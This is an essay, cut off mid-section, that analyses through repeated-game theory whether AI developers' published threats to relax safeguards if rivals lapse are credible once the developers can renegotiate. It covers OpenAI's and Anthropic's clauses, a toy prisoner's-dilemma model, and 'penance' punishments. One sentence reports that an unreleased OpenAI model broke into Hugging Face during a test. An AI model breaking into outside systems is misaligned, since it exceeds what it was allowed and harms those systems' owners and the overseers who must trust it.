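# Renegotiation-proofness of AI developers' threats to relax safeguards

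## What relaxation clauses threaten, and the game behind them

A relaxation clause is an AI developer's published statement that it may lower its safeguards if a rival does not keep comparable ones. Safeguards are measures to prevent severe harm from the developer's models, such as securing them against theft, limiting who may use them, monitoring their use, testing them before release, and delaying a release that is not ready. OpenAI published a relaxation clause in April 2025. Anthropic had one in its safety policy from September 2023 until it replaced the clause in February 2026.

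A relaxation clause can deter a developer from dropping its safeguards first. Suppose all developers keep their full safeguards (mutual restraint), and one considers a lapse, in which it releases a dangerous model without the usual protection to get ahead. If it expects the others to relax their safeguards in response, it can also expect a short lead and a more dangerous world, so it may decide against the lapse.

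When one developer lapses (departs first from mutual restraint), the others must decide whether to relax their safeguards as they said they might. Doing so would add to a danger that threatens them too, and the lapsed developer would also rather they didn't. Quite possibly every developer would now prefer to forget the episode and return to mutual restraint, and a rival that foresees this has little to fear from the clause. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, in the theory of agreements that no court enforces. They call the joint decision to drop a planned punishment renegotiation, and they ask which punishments would survive it.

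### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the protection each one requires. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI systems to speed up AI research, and it sets two thresholds in each area. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise that risk. A model with Critical capability opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, and it needs safeguards even during development. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

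The relaxation clause stands in a short section headed "Marginal risk". OpenAI supposes there that another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability and does not protect it comparably. In that case OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires in the capability area concerned. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the text, puts the conditions into one sentence. Before and while it relaxes, OpenAI would

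- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed;
- say in public that it is lowering its requirements;
- satisfy itself that the change adds nothing meaningful to the total danger of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and, as the full text adds, share information to back up that claim.

This is much more cautious than the version that reached the public. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, and contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier position that it would release nothing above "medium risk". Under the actual text, a rival's release allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards, but only to a level still above the rival's.

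As a threat, the clause is peculiar because the word "could" commits OpenAI to nothing. A developer that lapses learns only that OpenAI has reserved a right, and that OpenAI's leadership would decide whether to use it, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a committee of the board. The section sets no rule for how long an adjustment lasts or what the rival would have to do to end it. The promise not to raise overall risk meaningfully also works against deterrence, because the lapsed developer may have little to fear from a response that leaves the world about as safe as before. The response might still hurt it commercially, because a relaxation that brings OpenAI's release forward by some weeks takes customers from the rival even if it adds little danger.

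OpenAI can also respond to a rival without invoking the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for a deployment suffice, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models and the public evidence of how those companies protect them. The conditions listed above do not apply to that judgement. A rival's lapse could therefore slightly lower the standard for safeguards without OpenAI announcing an adjustment, although OpenAI does commit to publishing its reasoning for major deployments. This does very little to deter rivals, because they are unlikely to notice the response.

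### Anthropic's clause and what replaced it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first company framework of this type. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the blog of the AI-governance institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, though these may not all contain a relaxation clause. They also trace how Anthropic's clause changed.

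The original policy of September 2023 contained a very narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI itself would help in the defence. This hardly covered an ordinary competitor that had cut corners on testing. Version 2, which took effect in October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was on track to do so imminently, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

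The words "on track" matter for deterrence because a developer can be on track to cross a threshold before it has released anything. Under version 2, Anthropic could therefore have relaxed its safeguards in anticipation of a rival's lapse. A threat deters only if the rival can avoid punishment by holding back. A rival that expects others to treat it as lapsed because of a forecast has less reason to hold back. Two developers that each act on forecasts about the other could also both relax their safeguards without either having clearly gone first.

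Another problem was that few people seem to have known about the clause, which was in a footnote. Williams and Freund point out that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, yet many readers thought the company was bound to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. Some of them later felt misled. If outside observers who followed the policy closely missed the condition, competitors probably gave it little weight in their plans.

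In version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, Anthropic reversed this arrangement and dropped the implied commitment to pause. It now separates what it recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone, because in its view the strictest measures make sense only if others adopt them too. Anthropic (2026) plans to pursue the second group of measures "regardless of what others do". These include at least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, which combine automated filters, access controls and security measures. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with a high level of safeguards and reserve the right to lower it if competitors did not match it, but now starts with a lower level and raises it if other companies raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose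 safeguards are demonstrably more effective, provided the cost is comparable.

This changes the consequences of a rival's lapse, because Anthropic's unilateral safeguards stay in place whatever the rival does. Under the policy, the worst that can follow is that Anthropic doesn't add more. If a rival strengthens its safeguards, Anthropic may strengthen its own in response. A promise to match upwards avoids part of the difficulty described at the start, because keeping it makes nobody less safe. But Anthropic still has to take on the burden of matching, and "comparable cost" leaves it room to decline.

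Anthropic has since revised the policy, but its summaries of the three updates up to version 3.3 of 26 May 2026 mention no change to this arrangement (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.1 made explicit that the company remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, which allows Anthropic to be stricter than the policy requires but does not oblige it to be.

### Where the clauses stand in late 2026

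OpenAI's text may not last either. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, names two causes: OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, and an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. But when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, the link to the framework still led to the April 2025 version.

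OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a stricter practice. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for the next step. It is unclear whether the rewritten framework has been published, and so whether it keeps the section on marginal risk, whose last known wording dates from April 2025.

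A second OpenAI document limits how the company could use the clause. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI 2026), published on 28 May, explains how OpenAI meets its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further mitigations reduce that risk. The Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law. Relaxing only those extra practices would be a matter of reputation, but relaxing the commitments in the *Frontier Governance Framework* would call OpenAI's legal compliance into question. This suggests that OpenAI has less room for a lawful relaxation than the clause alone implies.

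No developer appears to have invoked a relaxation clause in public. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic could have kept its pause commitment in early 2026 and triggered the escape clause when the time came. They think this would have been worse than the rewrite, because it would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own addition to the risk was small even when it was not. OpenAI's clause creates the same incentive, since OpenAI itself assesses whether overall risk would rise. OpenAI could not use its clause without saying so, and in the autumn of 2026 it instead announced that it had paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not yet meet its safety standards.

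This is weak evidence about whether the threats are credible. The silence could mean that the threats deterred rivals, that no occasion to carry them out arose, or that a rival did lapse and OpenAI chose to let it pass.

### One period of the game

Relaxing safeguards is tempting because they are expensive and can delay a developer while its competitors advance. Constantin reports that the new monitoring OpenAI now requires in reinforcement learning for its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling the six-week delay in training the company's next model "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI has also acknowledged a competitive disadvantage from its September 2026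 pause, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

A small model shows how this temptation and the shared danger work on each other. It is an illustration drawn from no source, and its numbers fit no data; they are there to keep the arithmetic simple. Two developers, i and j, each choose a level of relaxation r in every period, from 0 (full safeguards) to 1 (wholesale relaxation). Developer i's payoff in the period is

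g(r_i − r_j) − (k/2)(r_i² + r_j²)

The first term is competition, where g measures the competitive gain from relaxing. It depends only on the difference between the two developers' relaxations, so whatever i gains by being laxer, j loses, and if both relax equally the term is zero. The second term is the harm from both developers' relaxations, which each developer suffers in full, whoever caused it. Because of the squares, the first small relaxation does little damage and each further step does more. The number k measures the developer's own stake in this harm, such as lawsuits, a regulatory backlash, or its people's exposure to a catastrophe that hits everyone.

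Set g = 4 and k = 10. If developer i raises its relaxation a little from the level r_i, it gains 4 per unit in competition and loses 10r_i per unit through harm. The two balance at r_i = 0.4, which is its best choice for the period. The rival's relaxation plays no part in that calculation, so 0.4 is best whether the rival keeps its safeguards or not. If each developer chooses between full safeguards and a relaxation of 0.4, there are four possible outcomes:

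| | Developer j keeps full safeguards | Developer j relaxes by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer i keeps full safeguards** | i gets 0, j gets 0 | i gets −2.4, j gets +0.8 |
| **Developer i relaxes by 0.4** | i gets +0.8, j gets −2.4 | i gets −1.6, j gets −1.6 |

A developer that relaxes its safeguards alone gains 1.6 in competition and suffers 0.8 in harm, for a net gain of 0.8. Its rival loses 1.6 in competition and suffers the same 0.8 in harm. When both relax, the competitive gains and losses cancel, and each suffers harm from two sources, for a payoff of −1.6. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individually sensible choices that leave everyone worse off. In a single period, each developer does better by relaxing, whatever the other does, so both relax, even though each would get 0 if neither did.

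The model assumes two identical developers, each of which sees at once what the other has done. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, requires the company to confirm a lapse rigorously, presumably because rivals' safeguards are hard to observe from outside. A more important limitation is that k counts only the harm that a developer itself cares about. The public, which would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, is not a player in the game, so what is best for both developers need not be best for anyone else.

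### The game over many periods

Developers interact again with every generation of models. Game theorists call this a repeated game, in which players face the same choice each period and can base what they do on what happened before. A plan for such a game must cover every eventuality, including what each developer does while all goes well, after a lapse, after a lapse during the response to that lapse, and so on. The part of the plan that applies from a given point on is called its continuation from that point. A relaxation clause roughly describes the continuation that follows a rival's lapse.

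The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's, so it determines how much a continuation counts today. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 now if it comes next period and 0.81 if it comes the period after, and a payoff of 1 in every future period is worth δ/(1 − δ) = 9 in total. Besides patience, δ reflects the length of a period and the chance that the game continues. It is lower if rivals need a long time to notice a lapse and respond, because the periods are then longer. It is also lower for a developer that expects the next generation of models to settle the race, because there may be no later period in which anybody could punish it.

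Consider the simplest plan that holds the two developers to mutual restraint. Both keep full safeguards as long as neither has ever relaxed; after any lapse, both relax by 0.4 for good. A developer that lapses gets 0.8 at once and −1.6 in every period afterwards, a total of 0.8 − 1.6δ/(1 − δ). If it keeps to the plan it gets 0. The lapse fails to pay whenever δ is at least 1/3, and at δ = 0.9 it comes to −13.6, a heavy loss for one period's advantage. (OpenAI's clause would not permit quite this response. Having promised to stay more protective than the rival, OpenAI would have to answer a relaxation of 0.4 with a smaller one.)

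To deter, the plan must also set a punishment that the developers would carry out. The usual test is subgame perfection, which requires that no single player can gain by departing from the plan at any point, even after a lapse. The plan above passes when δ is at least 1/3. Once both developers are relaxed, one that restored its safeguards while the other stayed relaxed would get −2.4 for the period instead of −1.6. Under a harsher plan, the wronged developer would answer a lapse with wholesale relaxation, r = 1, for good. It would then gain 4 in competition and lose 5 to harm from its own relaxation, a net −1 per period, whereas a relaxation of 0.4 would bring a net +0.8. Unless the plan also punished it for cutting back, it would cut back to 0.4 and be 1.8 better off in every period, so a rival that worked this out would not believe the threat of wholesale relaxation.

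Subgame perfection therefore rules out some empty threats, but it considers only what one developer can gain by moving alone. After a lapse, the plan that passed the test gives both developers −1.6 in every period, even though mutual restraint, which pays each of them 0, is still available. The punishment is Pareto-dominated, meaning that another available outcome is better for every player. Neither developer can escape it alone, but they can agree to return to mutual restraint.

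It would also not be hard for developers to talk to each other, and if they can negotiate safety standards, they can also negotiate an amnesty. People Matters reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on developers to compete while collaborating on common safety standards, so that those who put safety first would not fall behind.

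Now suppose that a developer considering a lapse expects the two sides to make up afterwards. It gets 0.8 in the period of the lapse and 0 from then on, as it would have without lapsing. The lapse is therefore worth 0.8 to it at any discount factor, while the wronged developer gets −2.4. Nothing stops the lapsed developer from doing it again later. If both developers reason this way, each relaxes in every period and gets −1.6, the same as under the punishment.

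## The view that a threat which hurts every developer will be called off

In the example above, two developers that expect to make up after every lapse end up with no restraint at all. The economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin argued that players who can talk to each other have good reason to expect reconciliation. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989) starts from the textbook account of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates because cheating would lead to permanent mutual cheating. Farrell and Maskin doubt that the players would carry out this punishment, because the victim can propose to overlook the cheating "just this once", as they put it in a short companion paper, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989).

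Farrell and Maskin's argument rests on what the players believed before anybody cheated. Two developers keep their safeguards only because each thinks that mutual restraint can last. A lapse changes neither their later choices nor the payoffs from those choices. If they had grounds before the lapse to think that restraint could last, they have the same grounds afterwards, and so they "will not abjure it just because one of them once cheated". Their advance agreement makes no difference, because no court would enforce the punishment and both would lose by carrying it out.

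Repeated games usually have a great many subgame-perfect plans, good and bad, and economists tend to assume that the players settle on a good one, presumably by talking before they start. Farrell and Maskin point out that players who can talk their way to a good plan at the start can do so again after a lapse. Anyone who expects AI developers to agree on mutual restraint in the first place should therefore expect them to be able to agree on it a second time. There is some sign that people in the industry would prefer restraint if it were mutual: according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement whose argument is that no company or country can slow down alone. (They are employees, of course, and their employers may see it differently.)

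*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) gives a similar example from family life, in which a parent warns a child that after one lie the parent will never believe the child again. The threat is subgame-perfect, because a child who is always ignored may as well talk nonsense, and the parent may as well ignore nonsense. But no parent wants to live like that, so one would expect the two to reconcile.

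One weak point in the argument is its claim that a lapse changes nothing. In Farrell and Maskin's model, the players know each other's payoffs from the start, so they learn nothing new when one of them cheats. But a developer that learns from a lapse that its rival is more reckless than it had thought may reasonably conclude that restraint won't last.

### The weak and the strong test

Farrell and Maskin turned the argument into a definition. A subgame-perfect plan has a continuation after every history, and the whole plan from its first period counts as one of them. The plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is strictly better for both players than another. Otherwise, players who had reached the worse continuation would both gain by switching to the better one. They could hardly object that the better one is unworkable, since it belongs to the plan they have already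 accepted.

The two players will call off a punishment only if forgiveness would leave both strictly better off, because a player who does at least as well under the punishment has no reason to agree to drop it.

Weak renegotiation-proofness lets past play influence what players do, though less than subgame perfection does. If past play had no influence, a lapse would have no consequences and no threat could work. A lapse can lead to an outcome that both players dislike under a subgame-perfect plan, but under a weakly renegotiation-proof plan it can only select between continuations that the players rank differently, so at least one of them has a reason to resist a change.

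Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray reached the same condition independently and at the same time, and called it internal consistency. In *Collective Dynamic Consistency in Repeated Games* (1989), they looked for plans that never prescribe a course of action the players would jointly wish to renegotiate. Economists have since proposed several stronger conditions, but Kivinen and Kuzmics report little disagreement that a plan must at least meet this weak one.

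Farrell and Maskin thought the weak test too weak. Suppose the two developers in the example both relax by 0.4 in every period, whatever either has done before. This plan is subgame-perfect, because 0.4 is each developer's best choice in any single period. It is also weakly renegotiation-proof, because every continuation is the same and so the list contains nothing better to switch to. An unrestrained race therefore passes the weak test even though it gives each developer −1.6 per period for ever. The developers might well know of a different plan that both would prefer, but the weak test only compares continuations on the list.

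A weakly renegotiation-proof plan is strongly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is strictly worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof plan. The permanent race fails the strong test if the developers are patient enough, because Farrell and Maskin prove that patient players in a prisoner's dilemma have a weakly renegotiation-proof plan that sustains cooperation.

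The strong test compares a plan only with others that pass the weak test, because it is no real objection to a plan that both sides would prefer one they would abandon at the first difficulty. Farrell and Maskin call the strong test "perhaps too demanding" because some plans that pass the weak test are, by their account, not truly credible, yet such a plan can still disqualify a good one if it would give both players more.

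In some games no plan passes the strong test. Farrell and Maskin's example is two firms that sell the same product and compete on price. If the firms are patient enough, then whichever weakly renegotiation-proof plan they adopt, both will at some point prefer another such plan.

Bernheim and Ray avoid this problem by comparing whole sets of plans. They accept a set if, whenever another set beats it, it beats that set in turn, either directly or through a chain of other sets. A set that meets this condition always exists. Farrell and Maskin understand the idea to be that players tempted by an alternative will reflect that it may not hold up either, but add that this reasoning might not convince anyone. In *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Safronov and Strulovici say that treating renegotiation satisfactorily is a longstanding challenge.

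This dispute matters less for relaxation clauses than it might seem, because the most obvious threats fail the weak test, and any threat that fails the weak test also fails the strong one by definition.

### Permanent and wholesale relaxation

The simplest plan, in which both developers permanently relax by 0.4 after any lapse, is subgame-perfect when δ is at least 1/3. But it fails the weak test at every discount factor, because each developer receives 0 per period in one of its continuations and −1.6 per period in the other. The punishment is more wasteful when the developers are more patient, and at δ = 0.9 each loses a total of 16.

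A milder threat has the same problem. If both developers relax for a single period after a lapse and then restore their safeguards, the developer that lapsed gains 0.8 and loses 1.6 one period later, so the threat would deter whenever δ is at least 1/2. But after a lapse, both would still rather skip the punishment and get 0 than carry it out and get −1.6. Making the relaxation smaller doesn't help either. If both relax by the same amount r, the competitive gains cancel and each suffers harm of 10r², which is a loss for any r above 0.

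Complete relaxation by one side hurts both developers, although it seems to punish only the lapsed one. Suppose the lapsed developer has already restored its safeguards and the wronged developer responds by relaxing its own completely (r = 1). The wronged developer loses a net 1 per period, as before, while the lapsed developer loses 4 in competition and 5 in harm.

| What happens after a lapse | Wronged developer, per period | Lapsed developer, per period |
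|---|---|---|
| Both restore full safeguards | 0 | 0 |
| Both relax by 0.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Lapsed developer restores, wronged developer relaxes wholesale | −1 | −9 |

The lapsed developer suffers nine times as much as the wronged one, and it would be glad to have the punishment called off. But so would the wronged developer, which gains 1 per period by stopping. The threat fails the weak test as well. (A punishment that paid the wronged developer more than 0 would be another matter, and it is through such punishments that cooperation survives in Farrell and Maskin's prisoner's dilemma.)

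OpenAI's clause faces a particular difficulty because the company has promised to remain more protective than its rival. Suppose the rival stays relaxed by 0.4. If OpenAI responds with a relaxation of 0.1, the rival is still 0.35 per period better off than under full safeguards, so the response hardly deters it. If OpenAI responds with 0.3, the rival gets −0.85 and OpenAI −1.65, and both would prefer to return to full safeguards. In this model, a response only hurts the rival above about 0.17, and any response that large also hurts OpenAI enough that both developers would call it off. The exact threshold depends on the made-up values of g and k, but OpenAI always loses when it relaxes less than its rival, because it suffers harm and is also behind in the competition.

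### Why foreseen forgiveness invites the lapse

The chance to renegotiate can make players worse off. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes by Ray (2006), illustrates this with a small game. Two players play two rounds, and in each round they both choose A, B or C. If both choose A they get 4 each, but a player who switches to B against A gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If both choose B they get 3 each, and if both choose C they get 1 each. Every other combination pays both of them 0. When both players expect to choose B, or both expect to choose C, neither can gain by switching alone.

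The players want to play A in the first round. To deter cheating, they agree to play B in the second round if both have kept to A, and C if either has not. Cheating then gains a player 1 point in the first round but loses them 2 in the second. The plan is subgame-perfect as long as the players give the second round at least half the weight of the first.

Now suppose somebody cheats and the two talk again before the second round. They can play C as agreed and get 1 each, or forgive the cheating and play B for 3 each. They will presumably play B, since by then it is better for both of them. But then cheating goes unpunished, and players who expect this cannot trust each other to play A in the first round. They play B twice and each get 3 in the first round instead of the 4 they could have had.

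The players could have avoided this if they had been able to talk once, agree on the plan and then, as Ray puts it, turn off the conversation. AI developers can't do that, because they share customers, regulators and standards bodies, and their executives make public proposals to each other.

The infinitely repeated game has no last round to reason back from, and the belief in restraint undermines itself directly. If the developers think that restraint will survive a lapse, they have little to lose by lapsing, so restraint won't survive. Defending restraint with the threat of a permanent race means claiming that the developers would race for ever after a single lapse, while assuming that they can sustain restraint if they want to. Farrell and Maskin consider this inconsistent, and on their terms it is hard to see how any threat that makes both developers worse off could be credible.

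### A game in which no cooperation survives

How much cooperation this leaves depends on the game. It leaves none in a modified version of stone-scissors-paper that Farrell and Maskin describe. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0, and both get 0 if they make the same choice. In a single round, each player does best to choose among the three options at random with equal probability. A third of the rounds then end in a tie, and each player gets 1/3 on average.

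The players could do better by taking turns to win, since they would never tie and each would average about 1/2. If δ is above roughly 0.82, a subgame-perfect plan can achieve this by having both players return to random play for good if either grabs a win out of turn. But random play gives each player about 1/6 less per round than taking turns, so both would want to drop the punishment, and the plan fails the weak test.

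A cleverer punishment does not solve this problem. A weakly renegotiation-proof plan can deter player 1 only if it includes a punishment that meets two conditions. Player 1 must be unable to get more by resisting the punishment than the plan normally gives player 1, or player 1 would resist. Player 2 must get at least as much from carrying out the punishment as the plan normally gives player 2, or both players would prefer to call it off.

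If player 2 punishes by always playing stone, player 1 can play paper and win every round. If player 2 switches at random between stone and scissors, player 1 can play stone and win half the time. In general, player 1 can pick whatever beats player 2's most frequent choice, and will win as often as player 2 makes that choice. Player 2 can't win more often than that, because only one of its options beats any given choice by player 1. So player 1, the offender, can always do at least as well as the punisher.

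It follows that player 1's normal payoff must be at least as high as player 2's. The same argument with the roles reversed gives the opposite inequality, so the two payoffs are equal, and this holds in every continuation of the plan. If one continuation had a higher payoff than another, it would be better for both players, which the weak test forbids, so all continuations must have the same payoff. A player who cheats therefore faces the same future as one who doesn't, so each makes the best choice for the current round, and the outcome is random play at 1/3 each.

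Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in the original paper's proof that certain conditions are sufficient for a payoff to survive renegotiation. They fixed the proof by making the conditions slightly stricter. The error does not affect the stone-scissors-paper result, which uses only the necessary conditions.

Such a complete collapse is rare, though, because it requires payoffs as finely balanced as those of stone-scissors-paper. Farrell and Maskin also report that for almost any choice of payoffs, patient players have a weakly renegotiation-proof plan that is efficient, meaning that no other feasible outcome is better for both. Renegotiation much more often rules out some agreements and leaves others. The two firms in their price-competition example can still share the full monopoly profit, but only if each gets at least 0.318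 of it. Without renegotiation, patient firms could sustain any split that gave both of them something. Kivinen and Kuzmics find a similar limit when an expert repeatedly advises a decision-maker whose interests differ. In the decision-maker's ideal outcome, the expert tells the truth and the decision-maker uses it entirely to its own advantage. The decision-maker can't get close to that outcome and has to compromise with the expert.

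Cooperation can also come and go. Ray describes a lender who can dictate which of two projects a borrower invests in. The borrower earns more from one, but the lender is indifferent, so the lender can credibly threaten to insist on the project that is worse for the borrower after a default. This makes larger loans safe, but the worse project can use only a limited amount of money. Once loans exceed that amount, insisting on it would hurt the lender too, so both would drop the threat and the loan falls back to its original size. Over a long relationship, loans rise and fall in cycles. The lender's threat works as long as the lender loses nothing by carrying it out, a condition that neither threat in the table above meets.

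### The missing application to AI developers

Nobody appears to have applied renegotiation-proofness to AI developers under that name. Researchers working on AI use the word "renegotiation" in another sense. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), for example, concerns programs that play on behalf of their users and renegotiate outcomes with each other.

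*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models a race between two developers. In each round, each company chooses between safe development, which advances it by 1 unit, and unsafe development, which advances it by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and unsafe choices bring a risk that the company loses everything it has earned. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game of this type in which each player is either always safe or always unsafe. If the maximum risk of losing everything is above about 0.515, a player facing a safe rival does best to be safe as well, so restraint needs no threat. Below that level, restraint would need a conditional threat, and it is unclear whether the players would carry it out.

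Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explicitly examines whether a threat is credible, although the players are governments that have agreed to pause frontier AI. If one government secretly advances and the other finds out in time, the second can resume development or keep waiting. In Gan's baseline, its payoff is 1.0 from resuming and 0.6 from waiting, so the threat to resume is credible. This is a sound test of what one player would do alone, but mutual restraint gives each government 2.5 before the cost of monitoring, and both would prefer it to the race. Gan's game rules out a return to restraint by assuming that a government that has started to advance can't stop its programme until the outcome is settled. If it could stop, the two governments would face the situation Farrell and Maskin describe, in which each would carry out the threat if acting alone but both would rather abandon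 it.

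## The view that the threat holds if the lapsed developer restores first

A wronged developer will readily call off a punishment that leaves it worse off than mutual restraint would. Permanent relaxation by both sides and wholesale relaxation by one side both do this, so neither survives renegotiation. Under penance, the lapsed developer restores its full safeguards, and the wronged developer relaxes its own for a limited time. The wronged developer benefits from this punishment, so it has no reason to call it off. Afterward it restores its safeguards too, and mutual restraint resumes.

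The order matters because only the wronged developer has relaxed its safeguards during penance, so it gets the whole competitive advantage. In the model, with a relaxation of 0.4, it gains 0.8 per period while the lapsed developer loses 2.4. The lapsed developer may well suggest that they forget the episode at once, but its rival would then give up that gain and get nothing in return.

### The conditions for a punishment that survives

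Theorem 1 of Farrell and Maskin gives the general conditions for two players. Suppose a plan pays them v_1 and v_2 per period on average as long as nobody cheats, and each of these is more than the other player could hold them down to by force. Call the pair of actions that the players take while punishing player 1 a(1), and the corresponding pair for player 2 a(2). A weakly renegotiation-proof plan with payoffs v_1 and v_2 exists, for all discount factors close enough to 1, if

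- player 1 could get less than v_1 in a period by making its best response to player 2's part of a(1), and player 2 gets at least v_2 from a(1);
- player 2 could get less than v_2 in a period by making its best response to player 1's part of a(2), and player 1 gets at least v_1 from a(2).

These conditions are also necessary at any discount factor, except that "less than" becomes "no more than". (The result that no cooperation survives in stone-scissors-paper used this necessary half.)

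The conditions do not include the offender's payoff from submitting to the punishment, which can be very low because the punishment can be short. But the payoff it could get by resisting matters, since nobody can force a player to cooperate in its own punishment.

Farrell and Maskin apply the theorem to this prisoner's dilemma, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 cheats |
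|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 cheats** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Player 1's punishment is to cooperate while player 2 cheats. Player 1 then gets −1. Cheating as well would raise this to 0, which is still less than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation. Player 2 gets 3, which is more than 2. Both conditions therefore hold, and by symmetry they hold for punishing player 2, so mutual cooperation survives renegotiation if the players are patient enough. The same punishments support every other outcome that gives both players more than 0 on average, because no such outcome gives either player as much as 3.

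The AI developers' choice between full safeguards and a relaxation of 0.4 is the same game in different units. Subtracting 2 from every number in the table and multiplying the result by 0.8 gives the developers' payoffs, and this rescaling doesn't change what any player prefers.

### How the proof works

Farrell and Maskin prove that the conditions are sufficient by constructing a plan. In its normal phase, the players cooperate. If player 1 cheats, the players play a(1) for a fixed number of periods and then return to the normal phase. If player 1 cheats during the punishment, the punishment restarts. If player 2 fails to carry out the punishment, player 1's punishment ends and player 2's begins.

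The punishment has to last long enough to wipe out player 1's gain from cheating. If players are very patient, we can check this by adding up the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating for one period and then being punished for one brings 3 − 1 = 2, while cooperating for two periods brings 4, so one period of punishment is enough. But the punishment must also be short enough for player 1 to go through with it. Player 1's average payoff from the start of the punishment, including the later return to cooperation, must be higher than the payoff from resisting. Patience helps because a patient player gives the return to cooperation a large weight.

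Player 1 then gains nothing by resisting, because it would get the lower payoff for a period and return to the start of the same punishment. Player 2 has no reason to stop either, since it earns at least as much from punishing as from cooperating.

The players must also have no joint reason to abandon the punishment. At any point during it, each player's average future payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from a(1) and from cooperation. The more punishment remains, the worse off player 1 is, while player 2 is at least as well off as under cooperation. So no continuation is strictly better for both players than another, and the plan passes the weak test.

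The proof that the conditions are necessary starts from the continuation that is worst for player 1 (or, if several are equally bad, the one that is best for player 2). Player 2 must get at least v_2 from it, or both players would prefer to restart the plan. Player 2 must also get at least v_2 in the first period. If its reward came only later, the later part would be a better continuation for player 2 and, by the weak test, no better for player 1, so the proof would have started from it instead. Player 1 can't get more than v_1 by cheating in that first period. If it could, it would cheat, because nothing worse than this same continuation could follow, and the plan would not be subgame-perfect.

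Günther and colleagues found a gap in the construction of the normal phase. When no single pair of actions gives the intended average payoffs, the players have to move between several pairs without ever making one continuation better for both than another. Farrell and Maskin assumed that independent randomisation would always produce a suitable pair to combine with a(1) or a(2). In a 2017 working version of the correction, which he wrote alone, Günther gives a counterexample with two useful outcomes. One gives each player 2, and the other gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of 0. All other combinations give both players 0. The players aim for averages of 2.5 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, but when they randomise independently, they land on the zero-payoff combinations too often to reach the payoffs that the construction requires.

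The repair has the players move between two other pairs of actions, one better than the target for player 1 and the other better for player 2. It also changes one of the punishments so that, after a single period of a(1), the players follow a sequence that starts slightly worse for player 1 than the normal one. The working version kept Farrell and Maskin's original conditions, whereas the published proof requires the slightly stricter ones.

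Mutual restraint between AI developers doesn't depend on any of this, because both developers keep full safeguards in every period. The correction could matter for a more complicated agreement, such as one in which developers take turns releasing first.

### Where punishing is harder

Penance works unusually well in the prisoner's dilemma, as Farrell and Maskin's two examples of competing firms illustrate. In both, the firms have no costs, a quantity x sells at a price of 2 − x, and the firms' largest possible joint profit is 1.

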